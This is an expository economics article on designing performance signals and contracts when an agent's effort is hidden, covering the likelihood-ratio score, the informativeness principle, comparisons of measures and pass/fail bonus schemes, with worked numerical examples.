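# Designing performance signals to reward an agent whose effort cannot be observed

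## Paying for effort that cannot be seen

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants another, the agent, to do work that takes effort, and designs a reward for it. The standard pair is an employer and a worker. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, adds an insurer and a policyholder who may or may not guard against theft, a landlord and a tenant who may or may not look after the building, and a plantation owner and a sharecropper. In each case the principal sees some consequence of the agent's effort but not the effort itself. The plantation owner sees a harvest, which depends on the weather as well as the sharecropper's labour. Because the principal cannot observe the agent's effort, it cannot pay for that effort directly, a problem economists call hidden effort or moral hazard.

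The principal can still pay the agent based on a signal, or performance measure, such as a harvest, a sales figure or a supervisor's rating. A signal is anything she can observe and reward, provided that effort affects how likely each value is. A contract sets in advance the payment for each value of the signal.

The general theory dates from the 1970s. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) credits James Mirrlees with the first general treatment and with making the problem tractable by treating the agent as choosing a probability distribution over results, instead of tracking effort and luck separately. "Effort" then loosely means whatever the agent does in private, and it matters to the contract only through its effect on the probabilities of different results. When they sign, both sides know the probabilities each choice would produce and how burdensome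 it would be for the agent, so only the agent's actual choice is hidden.

### One agent, one test

Suppose the agent either works or shirks. Working costs the agent an amount of money c, and shirking costs nothing. The principal then sees the result of one test, which the agent passes with probability 0.9 after working and 0.5 after shirking. An agent who refuses the job gets zero. For now, the agent is risk neutral, so only the average payment matters, not its spread.

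If the principal could observe effort, she would pay the agent c for working and nothing for shirking, so c is called the first-best cost of effort.

Since she can't, she offers a bonus b for a pass and nothing for a fail. Work brings the agent 0.9b − c on average and shirking brings 0.5b. The incentive constraint is the condition that the agent does at least as well by choosing the wanted effort as by any other choice:

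0.9b − c ≥ 0.5b, so b ≥ c/0.4 = 2.5c.

The smallest bonus that works is therefore 2.5c. The principal pays it nine times in ten, so her expected payment is 2.25c, more than twice the first-best cost. The agent keeps a surplus of 1.25c after the cost of effort. The contract thus more than satisfies the participation constraint, the condition that the agent does at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it.

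The surplus equals what an agent could expect to earn by shirking. A shirker passes half the time and so collects 0.5 × 2.5c = 1.25c on average, and nobody will work unless working leaves them at least as well off. The principal therefore overpays because of false positives, which are passes by agents who did not work. If shirkers never passed, a bonus of c/0.9 would be enough and the expected payment would fall to c, even though one worker in ten would still fail. Removing the false negatives instead, so that workers always pass but shirkers still pass half the time, would only lower the expected payment to 2c.

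All of this assumes limited liability, meaning that payments cannot fall below some minimum, here zero. The principal can withhold a bonus but cannot impose a fine. Without this limit, she could pay 1.25c for a pass and charge 1.25c for a fail. The gap would still be 2.5c, so the agent would have the same incentive to work, but her expected payment would fall to 0.9 × 1.25c − 0.1 × 1.25c = c. If the agent is risk-neutral and can afford the fine, the principal therefore loses nothing by being unable to observe effort. An agent who can afford only a deposit of 0.5c, forfeited on a fail, keeps a surplus of 0.75c.

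Limited liability can also prevent work that is worth more than it costs. If the work is worth 2c to the principal, she would gladly pay for it at the first-best cost of c. But under limited liability, getting the agent to work costs her 2.25c, so she is better off paying nothing and letting the agent shirk.

### The score

A single number captures how useful each result is for incentives. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, define it for two effort levels as

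z(x) = 1 − p₀(x)/p₁(x),

where p₁(x) is the probability of result x after work and p₀(x) its probability after shirking. Call it the score. A pass in the example has a score of 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 4/9, and a fail has a score of 1 − 0.5/0.1 = −4. A result has a positive score if work makes it more likely, zero if work makes no difference, and a negative score if shirking makes it more likely. No score can exceed 1, which only a result that shirking never produces would reach, but there is no floor. Across all results, with the probabilities that hold when the agent works, scores average to zero: 0.9 × 4/9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.

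Because p₁(x)z(x) is just p₁(x) − p₀(x), the incentive constraint has a compact form in scores:

Σ p₁(x) · u(w(x)) · z(x) ≥ c,

where w(x) is the payment after result x and u(w) is its value to the agent. A flat payment contributes nothing to the left-hand side, since the scores average to zero. Incentives come only from paying more where the score is higher. For a risk-neutral agent under limited liability this gives a handy price: a bonus attached to a single result with score z costs the principal c/z on average. For the pass that is c ÷ 4/9 = 2.25c, as before.

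### Pay for an agent who dislikes risk

Most people would take a sure 100 over a coin toss between 0 and 200. For such a risk-averse agent, each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before. Hidden effort then raises the principal's costs even if the principal can impose fines, because pay has to vary with results to give an incentive, and the agent will want compensation for that variation. The design problem is how much to vary pay and after which results.

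Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the answer that the later literature builds on, extending Mirrlees's formulation. With two effort levels and a risk-neutral principal, the optimal wage satisfies

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ·z(x) for every result x.

Here u′(w) is the value to the agent of one more unit of money at wage w, so 1/u′(w) is what the principal must spend to give the agent one more unit of utility. The constants λ and μ, both positive, are the multipliers on the participation constraint and the incentive constraint, respectively. After each result, the cost of giving the agent a little more utility should equal a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the score. Since 1/u′ rises with the wage, the wage depends only on the score and rises with it. If μ were zero, the wage would be the same for every result, so the agent would be fully insured but would have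 no incentive to exert effort.

Holmstrom justifies the score, over other measures of performance, as a ratio of how much a reward strengthens the agent's incentive to how much it disturbs the agent's insurance. Raising the agent's utility after result x strengthens the incentive in proportion to p₁(x) − p₀(x) and disturbs the insurance in proportion to p₁(x), the probability of x when the agent works. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives z(x).

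Numbers make the rule easier to see. Keep the same test, let u(w) = √w, let work cost 1 unit of utility, and suppose the agent could get a utility of 2 elsewhere. With visible effort the principal pays a flat wage of 9, since √9 − 1 = 2. With hidden effort, the agent's utility from pay must be 2.5 higher after a pass than after a fail, and must still average 3. That means 3.25 after a pass and 0.75 after a fail, or wages of about 10.56 and 0.56. The expected wage is about 9.56, and the extra 0.56 is what the principal pays for exposing the agent to risk. (The multipliers are λ = 6 and μ = 1.125.)

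Compared with the flat wage of 9, the agent receives 1.56 more after a pass and 8.44 less after a fail. The cut is larger than the bonus because of the scores. A fail is strong evidence against work, while a pass is only weak evidence of it, since half of all shirkers also pass.

The 1979 article has a more general version, in which effort a varies continuously and the principal may be risk averse as well:

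G′(x − s(x))/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ·fₐ(x,a)/f(x,a).

The agent receives s(x) out of a total payoff x. G and U are the two parties' utilities of money, f is the probability density of x, and fₐ is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The ratio fₐ/f plays the same role as z. If the formula gives a payment below the permitted minimum, the agent receives the minimum.

Hidden effort costs the principal nothing in some special cases. Holmström lists cases where luck plays no part, where the agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses, and where the right effort rules out some results of the signal. In the last case, if work always led to a pass, a fail would prove shirking. The principal could then threaten a penalty harsh enough that nobody would shirk, so she would never have to impose it. If the agent has limited liability, she cannot make that threat, and some of the cost of hidden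 effort returns.

### When higher output earns less

With a risk-neutral principal, how much a result is worth to her does not appear anywhere in the wage condition. Pay depends on output only through the score, and this can have odd consequences. Consider a salesperson with three possible results:

| Sales | Probability after work | Probability after shirking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
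| Middling | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Effort makes low sales rarer and high sales more common. But high sales come mostly from a booming market, where goods sell whether or not the agent works, so they are poor evidence of effort. The optimal contract therefore pays more for middling sales than for high ones. Holmström describes the same effect using a distribution with two humps, one for bad times and one for good. A fairly high sales figure can be a sign that times were good and the agent slacked.

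*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) has a starker example. Luck adds either 0 or 1 to profit with equal chance, and effort adds anything from 0 to 0.9. A profit of 1.0 then proves that the agent was lucky and made no effort, while a profit of 0.1 proves that the agent was unlucky and made a little effort, so it is sensible to pay more for the lower profit.

The condition that excludes such cases is the monotone likelihood ratio property. It holds, in its strict form, if for any two results x > y

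p₁(x)/p₀(x) > p₁(y)/p₀(y),

which is the same as requiring the score to rise with output. (With more than two effort levels, the inequality must hold for every pair of a higher and a lower level.) Milgrom shows that this is exactly what it takes for higher output to be better news about effort, in the sense that an observer would shift towards believing in more effort whatever they believed beforehand. Many textbook distributions have the property, among them the normal, the exponential and the Poisson when effort raises the mean. A pass/fail test has it automatically, provided that workers pass more often than shirkers. Where it holds, the optimal wage rises with output.

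Pay that falls as output rises also creates a practical problem, because an agent who can destroy or hide output will do so to earn more. Under the theoretically optimal contract, the salesperson in the table would hide part of a high sales figure. Holmström mentions this as another way to rule out decreasing pay.

Neither argument determines how steeply pay should rise or in how many steps, because that depends on the details of the probabilities, which differ from job to job. Holmström considers this a weakness of the basic model, since piece rates are used in many kinds of work and there is no reason to expect those jobs to have similar likelihood ratios.

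### Why the principal must commit to measure

Because the principal designed the contract so that a rational agent would work, she has no doubt that the agent worked, even before she sees the result. The wage condition nevertheless resembles statistical inference, with bonuses for results that suggest work and penalties for results that suggest shirking. Holmström admits in a footnote that, given her certainty, reading the condition as inference is "not quite accurate", though he thinks it matches how people reason in practice. In the lecture, he calls the resemblance surprising because there is "nothing to infer" when the result arrives.

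An agent who fails the test loses pay even though the principal knows the agent worked. The principal withholds the money because an agent who expected to be paid regardless would have shirked. The signal deters shirking only if the agent believes in advance that the principal will look at the result and act on it.

This is why the order of events matters. In Li and Yang's model, the principal first commits to a way of measuring and a wage for each rating. The agent then chooses effort, the data arrive, the measuring system produces a rating, and the principal pays. Without this commitment, the scheme can fail, most obviously when measuring is expensive. Suppose the test costs 0.5c to run, and the agent receives a bonus of slightly more than 2.5c unless a test shows a fail. An agent who has worked fails one time in ten, so testing that agent saves the principal about 0.25c on average, which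 is less than the test costs. A principal who is free to choose therefore skips the test, and an agent who foresees this shirks. Testing a shirker saves about 1.25c, so the principal would run the test, but an agent who expects a test works.

Neither always working nor always shirking is stable for the agent. In equilibrium, the agent shirks about a quarter of the time, which makes the test's expected benefit equal to its price: 2.5c × (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.5c. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies a related problem in which the agent hides production costs instead of effort. There too, the contract has to give the principal a reason to audit, which requires some non-compliance. The principal also audits more often than one who could commit to an audit policy.

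In Rasmusen's account, courts hold the principal to her word by punishing a broken contract if public information can prove the breach. A sales figure can prove a breach more easily than a manager's impression can. Holmstrom observes that employment contracts inside firms rarely mention monitoring information, and that workers often don't know what it contains. He thinks firms still honour the implicit bargain because they care about their reputation in the labour market.

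### What to observe and what to pay for it

The wage condition determines the payment for a given signal. Much of the classic literature covers only this problem, but a principal can often choose the signal as well. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) splits the principal's problem into a rule for when to stop collecting evidence and a wage based on the evidence collected. Li and Yang likewise define a contract as a monitoring technology paired with a wage scheme. Their motivating case is a call centre, where recorded conversations contain many clues about an employee's performance, such as the customer's mood and the employee's tone of voice. Speech software can condense these clues into ratings like "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The firm decides which clues count and how many ratings to use, and separately decides how much to pay for each rating.

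Under the informativeness principle, an extra measure is valuable exactly when it adds information about effort. This gives a fairly clear answer to which measures should count, but the number of ratings is harder to settle. Read literally, the wage condition calls for a different wage at every distinct value of the score (above any lower bound on pay), so a sales figure with a thousand possible values could need a thousand wages. Georgiadis and Szentes note that in the standard model, with the data taken as given, a single fixed bonus is optimal only if the score takes exactly two values, which they consider unlikely for a typical measure of output.

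Actual contracts are much coarser than that. Single-bonus pay is common in consulting and banking, according to surveys that Georgiadis and Szentes cite. They also cite Canice Prendergast's observation that its most common form may be the threat of dismissal, where wages barely respond to performance but workers who perform poorly lose their jobs. Firms may be ignoring useful information, or coarse schemes may be the better choice because of something missing from the basic model, such as the cost of gathering evidence or the ease of gaming a finely graded measure.

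The test in the worked example has two results, so it allows only two payments. If the principal could also see the mark behind each pass, she would have to decide whether a 95 should earn more than a 70, where to set the pass mark if not, and whether finer marks were worth paying for. These decisions raise the question of how many distinct outcomes a good reward scheme needs.

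## What makes one performance measure better than another

Before deciding how many grades to use, the principal must be able to tell whether extra detail is worth having. Economists know precisely when it is worth adding a second signal to one she already uses. Choosing between two different signals is harder, because the better choice can depend on the agent's attitude to risk and on the payments the contract allows.

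### Adding a second signal

Suppose a principal already pays according to a result x and could also observe y at no cost. The informativeness principle, which Holmstrom proved, is that y is valuable if and only if it is informative. "Valuable" means that some contract using both signals makes both parties strictly better off than the best contract using x alone. The signal y is uninformative if, for every effort level a,

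f(x,y;a) = g(x,y) · h(x,a),

and informative otherwise. Here f is the joint probability of the two signals. When the equation holds, effort appears only in h, and h does not contain y. The result x then carries all the evidence about effort that the pair contains, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. With two effort levels, the equation means that for a given x the score is the same whatever the value of y.

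A signal can be informative even if effort has no influence on it. In the previous section's test, workers pass with probability 0.9 and shirkers with probability 0.5. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent takes a hard or an easy version. Workers pass the hard version with probability 0.85 and the easy one with probability 0.95, while shirkers pass the hard version with probability 0.15 and the easy one with probability 0.85. The version alone gives no evidence of effort, since it depends only on the coin. But a pass on the hard version has a score of 0.82 and a pass on the easy version only 0.11, compared with 0.44 for a pass on an unknown version. If the agent is risk neutral and has limited liability, the principal would pay a bonus only for hard passes, and her expected cost would fall from 2.25c to about 1.21c.

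In Holmstrom's example, a repairman maintains one part of a machine, and his effort a determines how long the machine runs, on average, before that part breaks. The machine can also stop because of another part outside his control. After a running time of x, the ratio fₐ/f (the continuous version of the score) is (x − a)/a² if his part failed and x/a² if the other part did. So for the same running time, he should earn more when the other part failed. If the principal doesn't know which part failed, he must pay more to induce the same effort.

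The first half of the proof covers uninformative signals. If a contract's payments vary with such a signal y for the same x, that variation is a lottery whose odds do not depend on effort. The principal can replace it with a sure payment that gives the agent the same utility. This leaves incentives unchanged and, because the agent is risk averse, costs her less.

Suppose a contract ignores an informative signal y. After some result x, certain values of y are stronger evidence of effort than others. The principal can pay slightly more after those values and slightly less after the rest, keeping the average payment the same. If the adjustment has size ε, the added incentive is proportional to ε, but the cost of the added risk is only proportional to ε², because even a risk-averse agent is nearly indifferent to tiny gambles. A small enough adjustment is therefore worthwhile however noisy y is.

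This half of the proof doesn't hold for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, who gets a bonus only for the result with the highest score. With such an agent, a second signal that only separates bad failures from worse ones is informative but doesn't save the principal any money.

### Replacing one signal with another

Choosing between two tests is easy for the principal if one is a degraded copy of the other. Economists call a signal a garbling of another if someone could produce it by randomly relabelling the original's results, with odds that do not depend on effort. Suppose a clerk misrecords one in ten passes and one in ten fails from the earlier test. The probability of a recorded pass is then 0.82 if the agent works and 0.5 if the agent shirks, and the principal's expected payment to a risk-neutral agent with limited liability rises from 2.25c to about 2.56c. The Blackwell order,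 named after the statistician David Blackwell, ranks one signal above another exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that using a signal never costs the principal more than using a garbled version of it, provided that the agent's utility from money is separate from the disutility of effort. A principal with the original signal can imitate any contract based on the garbled one by randomly relabelling the results herself and paying what that contract prescribes. Each effort level then gives the agent the same chances of the same payments, so the agent makes the same choice at the same cost to the principal. If the agent is risk averse, the principal can usually save money by replacing the lottery after each original result with a sure payment.

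Gjesdal (1982), in *Information and Incentives*, derived a similar ranking for agents whose preferences are additive in money and effort, and found an exception for agents whose attitude to risk depends on their effort. Suppose the effort of working is equivalent to losing c in pay, and an agent values a coin toss between 0 and 4c at 2c when working but at 0.5c when shirking. With a flat wage of 2c, the agent shirks, because working is worth only c after effort. If the coin toss sets the wage instead, working is still worth c but shirking is worth 0.5c, so the agent works. The coin toss gives the agent a reason to work even though Blackwell's order ranks it equal to no signal. Gjesdal found that random pay is efficient when risk strengthens incentives enough to outweigh the two parties' dislike of it.

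### A strict test and a lenient one

Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of tests unranked. For example, it does not rank a lenient test that workers pass with probability 0.9 and shirkers with probability 0.5 against a strict test that workers pass with probability 0.5 and shirkers with probability 0.1. Producing the strict test by relabelling the lenient test's results would require turning fails into passes with probability −0.4. Producing the lenient test from the strict one would require leaving passes as passes with probability 1.4. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so neither test is a garbling of the other.

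The lenient test has a false negative rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.5. The strict test has a false negative rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Work raises the chance of a pass by 0.4 in both tests, so both require a utility gap of 2.5c between a pass and a fail.

For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, the strict test lowers the principal's expected cost from 2.25c to 1.25c, because she pays the bonus only half the time. The agent's surplus falls by the same amount, because a shirker would collect a tenth of the bonus on average instead of half.

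Now suppose the agent is risk averse, the principal can make deductions, and the participation constraint binds. The agent then keeps no surplus, and the extra cost of hidden effort comes from the variation in a working agent's pay. If workers pass with probability q, the variance of their utility from pay is q(1 − q) × (2.5c)², which is 0.5625c² for the lenient test and 1.5625c² for the strict one. The lenient test is better because it gives nine out of ten workers the same payment.

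| Agent | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, payments cannot fall below zero | 2.25c | 1.25c |
| Risk neutral, can pay a fine of 1.25c | c | c |
| Risk averse, participation constraint binds (square-root utility, c = 1, first-best cost 9) | 9.56 | 10.56 |

The better test depends on which constraint binds. When limited liability binds, false positives are expensive because they make shirking attractive, so the principal should choose the strict test. When a risk-averse agent's participation constraint binds, false negatives are expensive because the principal has to compensate the agent for the risk of failing the test despite working. The total error rate doesn't distinguish the two tests, since it is 0.6 for both.

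### How widely the scores spread

The disagreement comes from how the two tests' scores are distributed. When the agent works, the lenient test gives a score of 4/9 nine times in ten and −4 otherwise, while the strict test gives 0.8 or −0.8 equally often. The lenient test provides stronger evidence overall, but nearly all of it comes from fails. A risk-neutral agent with limited liability costs c divided by the highest score, so the strict test costs less. With square-root utility and a binding participation constraint, the extra cost of hidden effort is c² divided by the variance of the scores. That variance is 1.78 for the lenient test and 0.64 for the strict one, so the lenient test costs less.

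*Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* (Kim, 1995) gives a general test for comparing signals by the spread of their scores. A mean-preserving spread of a distribution replaces each value with a gamble whose average is that value. Kim showed that if one signal's scores are a mean-preserving spread of another's, the first signal is at least as cheap for the principal, under quite general assumptions about the agent's utility. Garbling a signal always narrows the spread of its scores, because a result that merges two others has a weighted average of their scores. Kim's test therefore also ranks every pair of signals that Blackwell's order ranks.

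With only two effort levels, the two criteria agree. When effort is continuous, Kim's test can rank more pairs of measures, because it compares scores only at the effort the principal wants, whereas Blackwell's order requires the same relabelling to work at every effort level. However, evidence about small changes in effort may not be enough. If the agent is tempted to arrive on time and then do nothing, a time clock that catches slightly late arrivals is little help. The usual proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the "first-order approach" is valid, meaning that ruling out small deviations also rules out large ones. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, even Holmstrom's principle can fail without that assumption.

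Kim's test doesn't rank the strict and lenient tests. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* points out that it can seldom rank the signals that two auditing policies generate. The paper's proposed extension of Kim's test often can, provided that the third derivative of the agent's inverse utility function (the money needed to deliver a given utility) has a constant sign. This sign determines whether rare large bonuses or rare large deductions are the more expensive way to vary utility. If the derivative is zero or positive, as it is for square-root and logarithmic utility, the lenient test costs less than the strict one when the participation constraint binds and nothing else restricts payments.

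### The payments a contract allows

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, compares performance measures through the payments available to the principal. In the model, the agent's effort changes the probabilities of several states, such as the success or failure of a project. The principal doesn't see the state, only a performance measure that gives noisy evidence about it. A matrix E describes the measure. It has a row for each state and a column for each result, and each entry is the probability of that result in that state.

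If v lists the agent's utility from the payment after each result, then Ev lists the agent's expected utility in each state. The agent's choice of effort depends on the contract only through Ev, so two measures that can generate the same Ev can create the same incentives. A measure that can generate more of these lists gives the principal more to choose from. The available lists depend on the limits on v, and Xia obtains a different ranking of measures for each set of limits.

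| Order | Utility from each payment | Problems it settles | Condition for E to rank above E′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column space | Any amount, positive or negative | Which efforts the principal can induce at all | E′ = EG for some matrix G |
| Conic span | Zero or more | Cost with a risk-neutral agent and limited liability | E′ = EG with no negative entries in G |
| Zonotope | Between zero and a cap | Cost in all the model's problems, including those with risk-averse agents | Every sum of columns of E′ equals Ev for some v between 0 and 1 |
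| Blackwell | (not specific to payments) | All decision problems | E′ = EG with no negative entries in G and rows that sum to one |

Under each order, one measure ranks above another if and only if it does at least as well in every problem of the class that the order covers. The column-space order also determines how measures compare on cost when the agent is risk neutral and payments have no limits, because the principal can then induce any feasible effort at its first-best cost.

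The ranking for risk-neutral agents with capped payments also applies to every other agent in the model. Xia's explanation is that risk aversion limits utility in practice, even if the contract does not limit money. Very large bonuses may add little utility, and very large deductions would make the agent refuse the contract. The result requires that the agent's attitude to risk not depend on effort, so Gjesdal's exception remains.

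Xia illustrates the orders with a firm that wants a worker to steer a project to "right" instead of "left". Its incentive scheme has to make the worker's expected utility from pay 2 units higher if the project goes right. The expected costs for three possible measures, with no payment below zero, are:

| Measure | Risk-neutral worker | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 70% of the time | 3.5 | 17.5 |
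| No information half the time, otherwise 80% correct | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| Strong result (80% correct) half the time, otherwise weak (60% correct) | 2.67 | 15.5 |

When the worker is risk-neutral, the second measure is better than the first because the firm can attach the whole bonus to the measure's most reliable result. When the worker is risk-averse, it is slightly worse than the first because it concentrates pay on a rarer event. The third measure replaces the second's uninformative results with weakly informative ones. This does not lower the firm's cost with a risk-neutral worker, but with a risk-averse worker the firm can add a small payment after a weak "right" and save more than a tenth of the cost.

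The orders are nested, so a measure that ranks above another in Blackwell's order also ranks above it in the zonotope order, and so on up the table to the column-space order. With only two states, the zonotope order coincides with Blackwell's. The conic-span order also coincides with Blackwell's if the better measure has no redundant results, meaning that no column of its matrix is a weighted sum of the others. With more states and some redundancy, the zonotope order can rank pairs that Blackwell's cannot. Xia attributes this to the fact that the principal uses each result only to choose a payment, whereas Blackwell's order covers decision-makers who may choose among many different actions.

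Even the conic-span order does not rank the strict and lenient tests, although the strict one was cheaper for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. An order has to hold for every problem in its class, including jobs where the principal wants the behaviour that usually leads to a "fail". In such a job the lenient test is cheaper, at 1.25c compared with 2.25c for the strict one. A principal who knows which behaviour she wants can therefore often choose between measures that no general order ranks. With a large amount of data, a principal can also rank measures by a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

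### When better information does not help

The results above support always collecting more information only if several conditions hold. One is that the principal can commit, because the imitation argument requires a principal with better information to keep a promise to act as if she had worse information. A manager who has promised to ignore the reasons for an employee's failure may be unable to resist excusing it once she learns them.

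The case for using every informative signal also assumes that the information is free. Holmstrom's proof shows that such a signal has some value but not how much. Its value is at most that of observing effort directly, which in the square-root example, with the lenient test already in place, is about 0.56 on a wage bill of 9.56. Holmstrom suggests cheaper ways to use an expensive signal, such as investigating only after a bad result or checking at random. Few firms judge managers relative to their peers, although peers' results can help separate effort from luck. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) asks whether this is a mistake or whether the benefit is small for the firms that don't do it. The question is hard to answer because the general model gives no simple measure of the gain.

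Restrictions on contracts can also make an informative signal useless. Holmstrom notes that his result may fail if the principal considers only a restricted type of contract, such as linear pay. If a payroll system can only add a fixed sum for each pass, the principal can't use information about which passes were on the hard version.

Under a restricted scheme, more precise information can even reduce effort. Cowen and Glazer (1996) showed that agents may shirk more when the principal is better informed, so she may prefer to limit monitoring even if it costs nothing. Suppose an agent receives a fixed prize if measured output reaches 10. With perfect measurement, the agent produces exactly 10. If the measurement could be off by up to 2, a cautious agent produces 12 to be sure of the prize. If the principal could freely raise the standard to 12, she could get the same output with perfect measurement.

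Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, found that a more precise performance measure can weaken the agent's incentive to work even when the principal chooses the contract optimally. In their model, the agent has limited liability, and pay rises with output only above a threshold. If the threshold is high, the agent needs good luck to reach it, and such luck is rarer when output is less random. The weaker incentive offsets some or all of the usual saving from better information.

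Finally, the probabilities have to stay the same once the agent knows how the principal will use the signal. Suppose shirkers learn what the strict test measures and pass it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, while workers still pass half the time. The score of a pass falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the expected cost of motivating a risk-neutral agent with limited liability rises from 1.25c to 5c, more than twice the cost of the lenient test. A principal who expects such gaming may do better to withhold an informative signal.

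## How many grades to give when the data are already there

When the principal already has detailed performance data, such as a year of recorded calls, the only decision left is how coarsely to grade them. The best number of grades depends mainly on the agent's attitude to risk. If the agent is risk neutral and has limited liability, pass and fail are usually enough, and the harder decision is where to put the pass mark. If the agent is risk averse, every extra grade lowers the wage bill, but by less than the one before.

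In an example that covers both cases, the score z is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2 when the agent works. By the definition of the score, the probability density after shirking is then 1 − z. The worst result is 1.5 times as likely after shirking as after work, and the best is half as likely, so no single result comes close to proving whether the agent worked.

### Paying all or nothing

Suppose the agent is risk-neutral and pay must be between zero and some maximum M, perhaps set by a budget or a pay scale. The incentive constraint requires the average of w(z) × z over a working agent's results to be at least c.

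The principal creates the strongest incentive by paying M after every positive score and nothing after every negative one. The positive scores contribute 1/8 to the average, so the incentive is M/8. If M is below 8c, no scheme can make the agent work. If M is exactly 8c, only this scheme can, and the expected payment is 4c because half of all workers collect the bonus.

With a higher maximum, the principal can afford to stop paying for some results. Dropping the payment after a score of z saves money in proportion to the result's probability, and it gives up incentive in proportion to that probability times z. She should therefore drop the lowest positive scores first. This leaves a single cut-off t, above which the agent gets M and below which the agent gets nothing:

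M(1/8 − t²/2) = c, so t = √(1/4 − 2c/M).

The expected payment is M(1/2 − t).

| Maximum payment M | Cut-off t | Workers who get the bonus | Shirkers who would get it | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8c | 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 4c |
| 10c | 0.22 | 27.6% | 17.6% | 2.76c |
| 20c | 0.39 | 11.3% | 6.3% | 2.25c |
| 100c | 0.48 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.04c |

As M grows, the expected payment approaches 2c, which is c divided by the highest possible score. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the maximum. Going from 8c to 10c saves more than going from 10c to any higher figure.

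The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistical testing, shows that no graded scheme can do better than a pass/fail cut-off. To a risk-neutral agent, a payment of M/2 is worth the same as a 50% chance of M. Every scheme with payments between 0 and M is therefore equivalent to a pass/fail test with a prize of M, possibly with some randomness in the marking. If workers pass this test with probability β and shirkers with probability α, the expected payment to a worker is Mβ and the incentive constraint is M(β − α) ≥ c. For any given β, the principal wants the lowest possible α, and by the lemma, the test that achieves this passes exactly those results whose likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ is above some threshold. The score rises with that ratio, so the best test is a cut-off in the score.

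A commission of 24c × z on positive scores also makes the agent work, and its largest payment is 12c. It costs 3c on average, compared with 2.54c for an all-or-nothing bonus of 12c.

This is slightly more complicated when many results have the same score. If a tenth of all results fall exactly at the cut-off, paying M for all of them may be too much, while paying nothing for them may be too little. The principal can then pay part of M for those results, which adds a third payment level, or pay M to a random fraction of the agents who produce them.

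*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same lemma to control engineering. The agent privately chooses between a cheap and a costly way of controlling a system, such as the frequency of a power grid, and the principal sees only noisy measurements. Although the agent is risk averse, the principal again makes the higher payment when the likelihood ratio of the measurements exceeds a threshold. With limited liability, the lower payment is zero. However, the paper restricts the contract to two payments from the start, so that agents can easily understand it. The result therefore shows where to set the pass mark but doesn't show that two grades are enough for a risk-averse agent.

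### A single bonus without a maximum

Without a maximum payment, the uniform example has no best contract. The principal can always save more by making the bonus larger and rarer, and her cost approaches 2c without reaching it. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, avoid this difficulty by assuming a finite number of possible results. If the principal sees only which percentile of workers' scores a result falls in, the best contract pays a bonus of about 202c for a result in the top percentile, where the average score is 0.495. The expected cost is 2.02c.

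In their model, effort a varies continuously and the agent can pay a fine of up to L. The optimal contract consists of a fixed payment and one bonus for the most favourable result. If h(a) is the probability of that result and C(a) is the cost of effort, the bonus is C′(a)/h′(a), and the principal's expected cost is

max{ C(a), C′(a)·h(a)/h′(a) − L }.

The ratio h′/h is the continuous version of the score, so the second term corresponds to c/z minus the fine. Each extra unit the agent can forfeit saves the principal one unit, until the cost reaches its first-best level.

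The principal therefore needs to know only whether the most favourable result occurred. Demougin and Fluet call this yes-or-no summary "mechanism sufficient". It omits evidence that would help a statistician estimate the agent's effort but that the principal would not pay for. It also lets them rank all performance measures for any given effort by h′/h, with higher values being better.

One example is an inspection with several independent checks. The agent gets the bonus only by passing all of them, so failing one check has the same consequence as failing every check. Suppose there are three checks, and workers pass each with probability 0.95 and shirkers with probability 0.8. Workers then pass all three 86% of the time and shirkers 51% of the time. The expected cost is only 2.48c, even though most workers earn the bonus. A bonus for passing at least two checks would cost about 10.3c, because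 nearly 90% of shirkers would earn it. Using only one of the checks would cost 6.3c.

The result requires a convexity condition because effort is continuous. If inspectors give a certificate only to nearly perfect work, for example, going from no effort to moderate effort barely raises the chance of getting it. A bonus large enough to reward the last bit of effort might then still leave the agent better off doing nothing. To rule this out, Demougin and Fluet assume that where effort raises the probability of a result that could trigger the bonus, it does so at a decreasing rate. The agent's best choice is then the level at which a little more effort stops being worthwhile.

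Economists usually guarantee this by assuming that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds and that the chance of finishing at or below any given mark falls with effort at a diminishing rate. Together, these stronger assumptions restrict every possible result, while the weaker condition restricts only those that might earn the bonus. The weaker condition also allows the most favourable result to depend on the effort the principal wants. Suppose that, at effort a, a first order is evidence of strength 0.8 − 0.7a for a little more effort, and a repeat order is evidence of strength 0.6 − 0.4a. The principal should pay for first orders if she wants effort below 2/3 and for repeat orders if she wants more.

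A bonus of 202c paid to one worker in a hundred would deter almost anyone who dislikes risk. Demougin and Fluet describe their result as extreme and attribute it to risk neutrality.

### More than one way to shirk

Agents can usually neglect their work in several ways. Each way adds an incentive constraint and has its own score, which compares a result's probability under that kind of neglect with its probability under proper work.

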